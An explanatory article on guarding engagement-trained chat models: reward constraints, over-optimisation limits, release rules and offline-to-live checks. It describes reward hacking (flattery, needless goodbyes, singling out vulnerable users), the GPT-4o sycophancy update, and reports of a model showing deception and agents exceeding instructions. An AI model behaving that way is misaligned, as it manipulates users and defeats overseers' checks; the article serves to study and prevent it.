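Here e, h and s are the scores for engagement, helpfulness and safety, E is the average over the policy's replies, and h₀ and s₀ are the floors. A safety floor of 0.95 excludes the flattering version, so the objective selects the warmer one.

A training algorithm can't apply a floor directly, so it usually works with the *Lagrangian*,

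L = E[e] − β · KL + λₕ(E[h] − h₀) + λₛ(E[s] − s₀).

The policy maximises L, while the algorithm adjusts the multipliers λₕ and λₛ, which can't go below zero. After each round, it raises λₛ if safety is below the floor and lowers it if safety is above. L is still a weighted sum at any moment, but the weight on safety keeps rising while safety stays below the floor. In the example, the warmer version scores higher than the flattering one once λₛ exceeds 6.

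*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises the best-known use of this idea, Safe RLHF, which learns helpfulness and harmfulness from separate sets of labels and limits average harm. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the general version, with a threshold for each additional objective.

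A floor on average safety lets safe conversations offset harmful ones. Under a floor of 0.95, the best policy is a mixture that flatters in 10% of conversations. Its average safety is exactly 0.95, and its engagement is 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the warmer version. The policy gains most by flattering the people who respond to it most strongly. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to single out the 2% of users who were vulnerable, which an average floor could easily fail to prevent. A floor for each group of users would help if the team knows the groups. Newer methods change the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes one that requires a high-confidence guarantee. Another method compares the whole distribution of harm instead of its average.

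*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty weight, applied whenever the average cost in a batch exceeds the limit. This is simpler to run, but the team has to set the weight high enough. With a penalty of 10 per point of missing safety, the flattering version scores 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, below the warmer version's 2. If the flattering version's engagement were 7, it would score 2.5 and rank higher.

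Another way to repair a weighted sum, without a constraint, is to limit how much a high engagement score can raise it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists a log-sigmoid transformation among the methods for combining rewards. If log sigmoid(e) replaces e in the example, the three sums become 0.97, 0.99 and 0.85, and the warmer version scores highest. Beyond a certain point, extra engagement barely raises the sum, so it can't make up for much lost safety.

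None of this research tested floors on a product that trains for engagement. Han and colleagues proposed rewarding hearts only when helpfulness is high but did not test the idea. Their set-up suggests why it might help. Each of their three rewards had its own set of prompts, so nothing scored helpfulness on the prompts that trained the model to attract hearts, and the model lost no helpfulness reward for a needless goodbye. Their proposal would apply to each reply separately, like Kaon's gate, so it would avoid the problem with averages. It would still depend on a helpfulness model that gives lower scores to replies with needless goodbyes.

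### Using user signals only to rank replies

Another way to limit gaming is to reduce the role of user signals in training. Nie and colleagues used their user-signal models only in *rejection sampling*. For each prompt from user traffic, one of their models generates several replies. The reward models rank them, and the top reply enters the training set if its score clears a threshold. The new version then learns to imitate the collected replies.

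This applies less pressure than reinforcement learning because the ranking can only choose among replies that a model has already written. The best of n replies can differ from the model's usual output by a KL distance of only

log n − (n − 1)/n,

a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses to compare methods. For n = 4 the distance is 0.64, and for n = 16 it is 1.84. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, since each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Without a penalty, the KL distance in the 2022 experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

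If a model writes a bad reply once in a million times and the reward model overrates it, choosing the best of four replies selects it about four times in a million, which is harmless. But if the model perfectly imitated the selected replies and the team repeated the procedure, the bad reply's share would reach 65% after ten rounds and 98% after eleven. Han and colleagues also chose the best of four replies, but over roughly 10,000 training steps while they kept updating the model. The protection at Meta's AI characters therefore comes from selecting once per version, with new traffic and a live test before the next selection, rather than from ranking itself.

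The division of roles also protects only against errors in the user-signal models. The preference model, which learned from annotators, still served as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the worst failure occurred.

### Limits on drift, length and style

Nie and colleagues use a running average of the starting model and later checkpoints as the reference model for the KL penalty, so the reference follows the policy during training. Such a penalty restrains sudden changes but does less to limit how far the policy moves from the starting model overall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a stronger penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) accept that the penalty reduces reward hacking but argue that it also blocks useful changes, because it acts on the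 probability of every word.

A length penalty targets one known trick. A simple form is

r − α · max(0, L − L₀),

where r is the reward, L the length of the reply and L₀ the length up to which there is no charge. With L₀ = 150 words and α = 0.01, a 350-word reply loses two points. In the Bradley–Terry model, it would have to be good enough to win 88% of comparisons with a 150-word reply just to break even, which is harsh on questions that need a long answer.

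Nie and colleagues added a penalty for long responses because their model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Together with changes to the data and the loss, the penalty cut such loops by 57.8% in live traffic. This is good evidence that the combined changes reduce one specific fault, but it doesn't show that length penalties prevent gaming in general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that study, a length correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

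Since a team can't penalise every trick in advance, Nie and colleagues also track stylistic features such as emoji, formatting and stock phrases like "I feel like". For each feature f they compare its average in the replies that the reward favours with its average in those it rejects:

gap = mean f(accepted) − mean f(rejected).

If a phrase appears in 6% of accepted replies and 3% of rejected ones, selection is probably spreading it. The team repeats the count after each training stage to find which stage caused a change. This works only for features someone has thought to count. A gap between the two rates may also reflect something users like.

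A failure is easy to blame on the wrong feature. The paper connects the failure of version 12 with aggressive use of emoji, but its appendix records emoji in 16.7% of that version's replies, compared with 20.2% for version 10, which did well with users.

### Version 12 and the win-rate limit

Nie and colleagues' most unusual guardrail is an upper limit on how often the reward model prefers a new version's replies to the previous version's. They measure this win rate before a release, on prompts from user traffic and on prompts from internal traffic, where data vendors, researchers and content specialists talk to the model. The table shows both win rates for the eight public versions, followed by the results of the week-long A/B tests.

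| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

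Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. With real users, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9% (±2.7). The team concluded that training had led the policy to produce replies that the reward model could not judge reliably, and that the model had overfitted to the user traffic behind its reward. They now aim for a win rate of 60%, treat 65% as the limit, and regard a large gap between win rates on the two kinds of traffic as a warning.

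A ceiling on the estimated win rate makes sense because a reward model tends to overestimate improvements. Before the public launch, human judges preferred each new version to the last in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model's estimates were 53.6% to 57.6%. A very high estimate is therefore more likely to include errors that training has exploited. But a real improvement also raises the estimate, so the ceiling will sometimes reject a better model.

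The table gives little support for a limit of 65% in particular. Versions 11 and 14 were also above it on user traffic, and both had large gains. The paper says that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 was at 68.1%. The team may have relied on a second reward model, which compares two replies directly. That model gave win rates of 64.0% for version 14 and 66.8% for version 12. Elsewhere the paper puts the limit at 70%, which would fit the table better.

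One failure can't establish a threshold. If one of the eight versions had failed at random, there would be a one-in-eight chance that it was the one with the highest win rate. Of the three versions with win rates above 65%, one failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%. Several other rules fit the data equally well, such as rejecting any version with an internal win rate below 49%, or any version with a gap of more than 11 points between user and internal traffic. The gap looks like the more informative warning, because it was 27 points for version 12 and the next largest was 10.8. But this pattern was found after the failure, so the team would need more failures, or deliberate tests of high-scoring versions on small groups of users, to choose between the rules.

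The user-signal models apparently did not detect the problem either. Their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12 and mostly matched the preference model's on which version was better.

### How much optimisation a reward model can bear

Research on over-optimisation offers a more general basis for such limits. The classic results come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, whose "gold" reward model stood in for true quality. When the researchers selected the best of n replies by a weaker model's score, true quality followed

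R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how fast errors take over. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, true quality peaks at 1.0 when KL is 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 replies. With 22,000 replies, true quality falls to 0.75 even though the reward score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d), but used far more KL to get the same effect, so a KL limit that suits one method can't be assumed to suit the other.

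A team that knew the reward at which the gold score peaks could stop there. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method called constrained PPO that does this. The researchers first train without a KL penalty and plot the reward against the gold score to find the peak. They then train again with multipliers that hold the reward near that value. Meta's win-rate ceiling is a rough version of the same idea. This is difficult for a product because finding the peak requires the true score. Live tests could supply a few points on the curve, but each would require showing users a different version of the model.

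Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, M, that trained the reward model. They prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among replies, K is the KL budget, and p describes how far comparisons made on one prompt carry over to others. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain, so the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of M. Ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of about 2.3. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by just 37%.

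Experiments tested how the best achievable quality depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in that quality. Plain log M did nearly as well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy labels, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish steeply. The experiments selected or reweighted existing replies and did not train a policy.

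Having billions of logged actions does not justify optimising hard, because the formula gives only an upper limit and the noise in these experiments was random. The trend held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, but engagement signals also have systematic errors. For example, if users tend to give hearts to farewells, a larger log only provides stronger evidence of that tendency. Collecting new comparisons from the updated policy may help more than adding data of the old kind. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank over repeated rounds of data collection and training, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and never eliminated the problem.

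Systematic errors also limit what a team can gain by averaging several reward models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that J judges are worth when their errors have an average correlation ρ:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four judges provided about as much information as 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56 between their errors. Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal the error they share. If every judge overrates goodbyes by one point, the scores look exactly as they would if goodbyes really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so the team needs outside evidence of quality.

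Averaging still helped somewhat. When choosing among a very weak model's replies to school-level maths problems, five judges together picked a correct answer about 10% of the time, and single judges about 7%. The average also overestimated the quality of its picks much less than single judges did. None of the more elaborate ways to combine the judges clearly beat the plain average. For engagement training, this suggests combining models that learned from different sources, such as annotators, surveys and reactions, because five models trained on heart reactions would probably all score goodbyes highly. Meta's two preference models both rated version 12 higher on user traffic.

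*Early stopping* ends training when another measurement gets worse, even if the reward is still rising. *EvalStop* (2026) tracks the model's results on a separate evaluation, and in simulations it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy training runs. However, the researchers modelled the faulty runs on the 2022 curves, so the test assumed the kind of decline that the method is designed to detect.

Miao and colleagues propose a warning sign of reward hacking that needs no new quality labels. They measure how far the reward model's internal representation of each reply is from its representations of replies generated before reinforcement learning. They flag the reply as an outlier if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If 8% of replies are outliers, far more than chance would produce, the replies have changed during training. Across four language models and 15 datasets,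 replies that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers.

An unusual reply can be unusually good, so a rising share of outliers is a reason to read them before stopping the run. Missing a bad reply because it looks ordinary is a more important error for engagement. An ordinary goodbye resembles thousands of goodbyes the model wrote before training, so it may not count as an outlier even when the user isn't leaving.

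## Guardrails in live tests and release decisions

A company usually tests a new version on a small share of real users before releasing it to everyone. The test produces dozens of metrics, and some will look good by chance. If a version changes nothing and the team checks 20 unrelated metrics at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have moved. People who have worked on the version for months will be tempted to pick the favourable results. They can guard against this by writing down, before the test starts, which results would lead to a release.

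### Writing the release rule

A release rule specifies one primary outcome that has to improve and a few other metrics that must not worsen by more than a margin the team sets for each. The margin can't be zero because no test can prove that a metric hasn't worsened at all.

The rule also fixes the length of the test. If users join throughout the first week, seven-day return takes two weeks to measure. A team that checks the results every day for a week and stops at the first significant difference will get a false positive in about 17% of tests where there is no real difference, instead of 5%. The rule should still allow stopping on any day for apparent harm, because a false alarm only causes a delay.

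Finally, the rule specifies who can stop the release. For Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues deploy only versions that pass both automated safety checks and a review by *red teamers*, people who deliberately try to provoke failures. Someone also needs the power to block a release over other metrics, preferably someone whose success doesn't depend on engagement.

Without a written rule, a team can easily accept weak evidence as sufficient. Before the public launch, Nie and colleagues ran small A/B tests on three versions. Breadth and depth rose in every test, and the team took confidence from the consistent direction even though some of the intervals included zero. If the versions had no effect, any one metric would still rise in all three tests one time in eight.

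### When an insignificant fall should block a release

Suppose a story-writing app tests a version that raises session time by 8%. The share of users who return within seven days falls by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +0.2. The release rule allows a loss of at most 1.0 point.

The release fails because the interval includes losses of up to 1.4 points, so the test hasn't ruled out a loss larger than the rule allows. A team that looks only for significant harm would release the version, because the interval also includes zero and the fall isn't statistically significant.

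This is a *non-inferiority test*, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment isn't much worse than an existing one. The version passes only if the whole interval lies above the allowed loss. The table compares the two ways of deciding, assuming 40% of users normally return.

| Users per group | Change in returns | 95% interval | Significant fall? | Passes with an allowed loss of 1.0? |
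|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | −0.6 | −1.4 to +0.2 | No | No |
| 205,000 | −0.6 | −0.9 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.0 | −3.0 to +3.0 | No | No |

The second version passes even though it almost certainly loses some users, because the team decided in advance that a loss of that size was acceptable. "No significant harm" is a bad rule because, as the third row shows, it is easiest to satisfy with a test too small to detect harm.

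A failed test doesn't prove that the version is harmful. With 29,000 users per group, even a version with no effect on returns would pass only about 69% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 38,000 per group, and the team should calculate the group size it needs before the test. If the version really lowers returns by 0.6 points, an 80% chance of passing requires about 235,000 per group.

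The allowed loss should reflect what the team is willing to give up, not what the test can conveniently detect. A one-point loss here means losing one in 40 of the people who return. Small losses also add up. Eight releases that each lose 0.4 points could all pass, for a total loss of 3.2 points.

### Longer sessions with fewer returns

Kaon has a simpler rule for its companion and story apps. If time spent rises while the return rate falls, the company immediately restores the previous version. It also watches for padding, complaints and sudden increases in regenerated replies.

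The story-writing app above would trigger this rule. In Kleinberg's model, longer sessions with fewer visits suggest that people have trouble stopping, so the rule tests for the right pattern. However, Kaon doesn't specify how large or how certain the fall in visits must be. If a version had no effect and the two measurements were independent, chance would produce this pattern a quarter of the time. A useful change can also produce it, since an assistant that solves a whole spreadsheet problem in one long session may save the user from coming back the next day.

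The more serious gap is that the rule misses gaming that raises both chatting time and retention. Daily streaks, cliffhangers and a companion that makes people feel guilty for leaving can lengthen sessions and bring people back. Kaon's live test raised both measures, so its rule would not have triggered. Better stories could explain the gains, but so could a stronger habit that users would rather not have. Complaints and regenerations may not reveal the difference, since someone who enjoys flattery has little reason to complain or ask for another reply. The release rule therefore needs at least one measure that doesn't come from engagement.

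### Averages that rise when people leave

Even an accurately measured metric can improve because the product got worse. Nie and colleagues define their two outcomes as

breadth = average over all users of (periods active / periods in the test)

depth = total activity / number of users who were active at all.

The second formula leaves out everyone who did nothing during the test. In the example below, 50 heavy users stay and 50 light users leave. The heavy users are active every day of the week, and the light users were active on one day.

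| | Before | After the light users leave |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from 50 heavy users | 500 (10 each) | 500 (10 each) |
| Messages from 50 light users | 100 (2 each) | 0 |
| Total messages | 600 | 500 |
| Depth | 6 | 10 |
| Breadth | 57% | 50% |

Depth rises by two thirds even though nobody sends more messages than before. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the new version affects which users remain in the average. Breadth is calculated over all 100 users, so it falls, which is the main reason to report it alongside depth.

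But breadth can miss users leaving as well. If 100 users are each active three days a week, breadth is 43%. If half of them leave and the rest are active six days a week, it is still 43%. A team would see steady breadth and probably greater depth, and might call that a success. It is safer to also report the share of assigned users who were active at all and the total activity per assigned user.

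The design of Meta's tests is otherwise sound. Nie and colleagues usually assign about 10% of traffic at random to the new version and 10% to the current one, then compare them over a week. They apply the same inclusion criteria to both groups and report each result as a percentage change from the current version, with an interval that allows for uncertainty in both averages.

The tests compare whole releases, though, and a release can contain several changes. Version 9 introduced images on request, and the team credits that feature with the version's 1.7% gain in breadth. In version 10, the model also began to add images when it judged that they would enrich the conversation, and the team calls this the main cause of a further 2.1% gain. Someone who saw only the two A/B results might have attributed the gains to better conversation. To learn which change helped, a team has to test the changes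 separately. It also has to test the combination, because changes that look harmless alone may do harm together.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

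OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so the new reward probably amplified the shift. In some cases memory made the effects worse, though OpenAI has no evidence that it generally does.

The model then went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What it examined | What happened |
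|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious use, and topics such as suicide and health | These could block a launch, but none measured sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

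The A/B test used the same thumbs ratings that the update had trained the model to attract, a weakness that more users would not have fixed. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to agreement, that tendency raises both the reward in training and the result in the test, so the test can't work as an independent check. Side-by-side choices and usage are different measurements, but flattery can raise those scores too.

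OpenAI chose the good numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update. The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that ChatGPT had praised an absurd business idea and endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

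Press reports describe a clearer warning than OpenAI does. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, says the version won its A/B tests because users returned more often. It also says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management approved it to prioritise engagement. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, people inside the company had doubts, but the company gave more weight to the metrics.

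If returns did rise, neither of the rules discussed so far would have stopped the update. It would have passed a non-inferiority test on retention, and Kaon's rule reacts only when returns fall. The update might also have passed a longer A/B test with the same metrics. The fault was visible in the replies within days of the full release, so the company mainly needed a metric that would detect it.

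In a simple test for sycophancy, the team gives the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and measures how much more favorably the model judges it when the user is the author. The release rule can set a margin for this difference, as it does for returns.

No list of tests will cover every fault, so there is a case for also letting expert testers stop a release. However, a few employees may simply dislike a tone that most users prefer. As a compromise, testers could suspend the release until someone has investigated. A complaint that the model "feels off" is too vague to settle the matter, but it is a good reason to read a few hundred conversations and find out what prompted it. A delay of a few days would have done little harm in April 2025.

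### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with behaviour, including deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to explain even small updates in future.

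Three months later, Georgetown Law found in a brief that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also asked who had authorised the update and what score a model needed for release. Outsiders can't judge whether a company follows its release rule without knowing it.

There is now stronger evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model because of how it behaves. In September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking back. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) adds that OpenAI had paused training of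 its most advanced models the week before, after its agents exceeded their instructions.

This decision fits the 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, but it was probably easier than the one about GPT-4o because the company had identified a serious fault and was under public pressure to slow down. A harder test would be a model that users like and return to more often, but that makes a few testers uneasy for reasons they can't yet explain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, places alignment tests and close monitoring at the stage when only employees use a model, so these checks at least come before any engagement results.

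### Effects that a week can't show

People often use something more just because it is new. Suppose the novelty of a livelier style makes users send 9% more messages on the first day, and this effect halves every three days, while slightly worse replies permanently reduce messages by 1%. Over a one-week test, the net gain averages 4%. The net effect turns negative on day 11 and is close to −1% by the fourth week. The opposite can happen when users dislike an unfamiliar tone at first and then get used to it.

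Plotting the effect against the number of days since each user first received the new version can reveal such a trend. The plot should include everyone in the test, because the people still active on day seven may be the ones who liked the change. If the effect is shrinking quickly, the weekly average is a poor forecast, and the team should extend the test under a rule it wrote beforehand.

Habits develop in the other direction, starting small and growing over weeks or months. Someone may take that long to start using a companion app every evening, and longer still to regret it. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes an early attempt to study such effects. OpenAI and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month while they used it daily. A month is much better than a week for studying how people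 feel, but the participants had signed up to use ChatGPT every day, so their visits are little evidence of whether the model itself makes people return more often than they want to.

Even a study with 981 participants can miss rare harm. If one user in a thousand were seriously harmed, there would be a 37% chance that the study included none of them.

Including more users in a test helps, but averages still hide what happens to small groups. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, as in one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues. If a new version raises the share of vulnerable users who have a harmful exchange from 5% to 15%, while the share among everyone else stays at 1%, the overall share rises only from 1.08% to 1.28%. A team would need about 46,000 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If it could identify the vulnerable users and compare them separately,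 about 7,000 users per version would be enough, because they would include the roughly 140 vulnerable users needed for that comparison.

The team has to define the groups from information it had before the test, since the new version may change what people reveal about themselves. It should also choose only a few groups, or it will get false alarms as it would with 20 metrics. For a chat product, this conflicts with privacy, because finding people who are lonely or in distress means analysing sensitive conversations. Testing the model on simulated vulnerable users before release avoids the privacy problem, but the simulated users have to resemble the real ones.

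### Holdout groups and delayed surveys

A *holdout group* is a small random group of users who keep an old version for months while everyone else receives new releases. Comparing the two groups measures the combined long-term effect of those releases, including losses that were each small enough to pass a non-inferiority test.

If an app with two million users holds out 1% of them, the holdout group has 20,000 people. With a return rate of about 40%, the company can measure the difference in return rate between this group and everyone else to within about 0.7 percentage points. The loss of 3.2 points from eight apparently acceptable releases would be obvious.

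A holdout also tests whether gains last. Each of Meta's A/B tests lasted only a week, so the results don't show whether the gains from one version lasted after the next was released. Nie and colleagues report that engagement grew strongly over the nine months after the public launch but acknowledge that the model updates don't explain all of the growth. Keeping a group of users on the last pre-launch version would have shown how much they do explain. A long holdout can be worthwhile because effects can change over time. In Facebook's clickbait experiment, the effect on activity reversed between the first month and the second year.

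Holdouts are harder to run for a chat assistant than for a news feed. The company has to keep an old model running, and the people who use it miss improvements. They must still receive urgent safety fixes, which makes the comparison less clean. New users also have to be added to the group at random as they arrive, or the company will learn only about people who joined before the holdout began. And a holdout measures the total effect without showing which release caused it. A company can start a new, smaller group at each major release and return its members to the current version after a few months, which narrows the possible causes and limits how long anyone goes without improvements.

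Engagement in a holdout group still can't show whether people are glad they spent the time. To find out, the company can survey both groups after the same delay, and the release rule can also set a margin for satisfaction. The company should compare response rates before comparing answers, because a new version may drive away the people who would have complained.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
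| Invited | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Answered | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Satisfied | 2,100 (70%) | 1,800 (72%) |

The new version appears slightly better, but if the 500 missing people had answered and only 40% of them had been satisfied, its satisfaction rate would be 67%. A difference in response rates this large should block the release until the team has reached some of the people who didn't answer, for example by email instead of in the app.

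These results arrive long after the one-week test, so the first release has to be provisional. The rule should state in advance which result would reverse the release, such as a loss of more than one point in the holdout comparison after three months. The company also has to keep the previous version ready to run. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in about a day because it still had the earlier model.

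## Checking offline scores against live experiments

A team that trains a chat model produces far more candidate versions than it can test on users. Every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and every rewording of the model's standing instructions is a candidate, but a live test takes up user traffic for a week or more. Teams therefore score candidates offline, on a fixed set of prompts, and run live tests only on the ones that score best. If the offline scores predict live results poorly, teams waste tests on weak candidates and discard good ones without learning of the mistake.

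One check is to compare past offline scores with the live results that followed. Han and colleagues did this for Meta's model of heart reactions. Ten versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, and each version's average score was compared with the change in heart reactions in its A/B test. The correlation was 0.95.

### What ten versions can show

With ten points, a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% interval from about 0.80 to 0.99, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. But the score is still only a rough guide when two versions score close together. If scores and live results both follow a bell curve, then at this correlation the score puts about 90% of randomly chosen pairs of versions in the right order. When two versions' scores differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, it orders them correctly only about 70% of the time.

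The correlation also doesn't show whether the score works among similar versions. Suppose five of the ten versions came from an old model and five from a new one that users liked much more, and the score was useless within each group. The correlation would still be 0.95 if the gap between the groups were about nine times the spread within them.

None of the ten versions was trained directly on the heart score, so the result applies to ordinary model changes. When the team did train on it, the score still predicted reactions accurately, but the replies got worse in other ways. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because on its own it would mostly measure a positive tone. The 0.95 is also not evidence about retention.

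### From a label to a live result

Li and colleagues, also at Meta, ran a larger check on a multi-turn assistant. They treat an offline prediction as depending on three alignments, any of which can fail.

| Alignment | What has to hold | Their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Label to outcome | The behaviour that the classifier predicts represents what the live test measures | A return within six hours, standing in for engagement over seven days |
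| Scorer to behaviour | The classifier responds to real differences between candidates, including replies unlike those in old logs | A language model that estimates the chance of a return from the conversation and the reply |
| Test suite to experiment | The test cases, the averaging and the calibration preserve the differences that appear live | 4,832 fixed cases and a formula fitted to past experiments |

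The order matters when a prediction fails, because if six-hour returns have little to do with engagement over a week, a more accurate classifier or better test cases won't help. The scorer needs more than high accuracy on old logs, since an earlier model wrote the replies in those logs.

The six-hour label is 1 if the user starts a new session within six hours of the end of the current one, and 0 otherwise. The training data includes only sessions whose six hours have passed. To score a candidate, the team takes 4,832 logged conversations, each cut off at a message from the user, and has the candidate write the next reply. The classifier estimates the chance that the user will return after each reply. The raw score is the candidate's average minus the average for the control, the version it will compete against.

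A difference in this average isn't yet a forecast of a live effect. The team converts it with

predicted effect = d · (β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄).

One of the z values is the raw score. Another records whether the candidate is in a higher, lower or equal *capability tier*, a coarse ranking of models that the company assigns before scoring. The appendix mentions measures of formatting and output length. The weights β come from past experiments, and Meta hasn't published them. The value d adjusts for the length of the live test, with three days as the reference. The formula has no constant term, so it predicts no effect for a candidate that matches its control on all four measures.

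### Abstaining and freezing the formula

Li and colleagues use their score to name a winner only when resampling gives a clear result, because naming one every time would often mean guessing. They draw 4,832 cases at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, and recompute the prediction. They do this 10,000 times and take the interval that contains the middle 95% of the predictions. If the interval includes zero, they don't name a winner. On 286 earlier comparisons, the raw score gave the wrong direction 8 times with this rule and 18 times without it.

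The interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases are in the suite. It leaves out the randomness in a candidate's replies, errors in the fitted weights, and whatever the formula can't predict about live users. So an interval that excludes zero doesn't mean the call has a 95% chance of being right.

The team chose its formula from 32 alternatives by testing them on past experiments. With so many options, one may fit the old results by luck. To guard against this, they froze the formula and its weights before applying them to experiments that started later. They also completed every offline evaluation before any user saw the candidate. However, they decided how to analyse the results only after the outcomes were known, which left some room to choose a favourable analysis.

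### The replication result

The main test covered 113 comparisons from eight experiments. In 68 of them, the live test found a statistically significant effect. The calibrated score made 75 calls, and 58 of those matched a significant effect in the right direction. This gives

precision = 58/75 = 77.3%

recall = 58/68 = 85.3%

F1 = 2 · 58/(75 + 68) = 81.1%.

Precision is the share of calls that were right, recall is the share of live effects that the score found, and F1 combines them. The other 17 calls were on comparisons where the live test found no clear effect. None pointed in the wrong direction. The raw score made 31 calls in the wrong direction and had an F1 of 34.3%, slightly worse than the 37.6% or so expected from flipping a coin for every comparison.

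F1 is more informative here than the share of decisions on which two methods agree, since that share can be high simply because most tests show no effect. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports 95% agreement between two-week and two-month conclusions at Netflix, but the two-week forecasts found only 65% to 79% of the versions that the two-month results would have launched.

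The 113 comparisons provide less evidence than 113 independent ones would, because several candidates in an experiment can share a control group. When Li and colleagues resampled whole experiments, the gain over the raw score ranged from 31 to 68 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single experiment. The F1 score itself is less certain. It falls to 63.0% if every experiment counts equally, partly because two experiments that had only one comparison scored zero. In the largest experiment, which had 36 comparisons, it was 51.6%.

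### Where the gain came from

Almost all of the improvement came from comparisons between models of different capability tiers.

| Comparisons | Score | Live effects | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers (35) | Raw | 35 | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| Different tiers (35) | Calibrated | 35 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| Same tier (78) | Raw | 33 | 40 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
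| Same tier (78) | Calibrated | 33 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

The raw score got nearly every comparison between tiers backwards, and the tier term corrected them. For example, if the classifier contributes +0.6 to a prediction and the tier term contributes −2.6, the prediction is −2.0, even though the raw score favoured the candidate.

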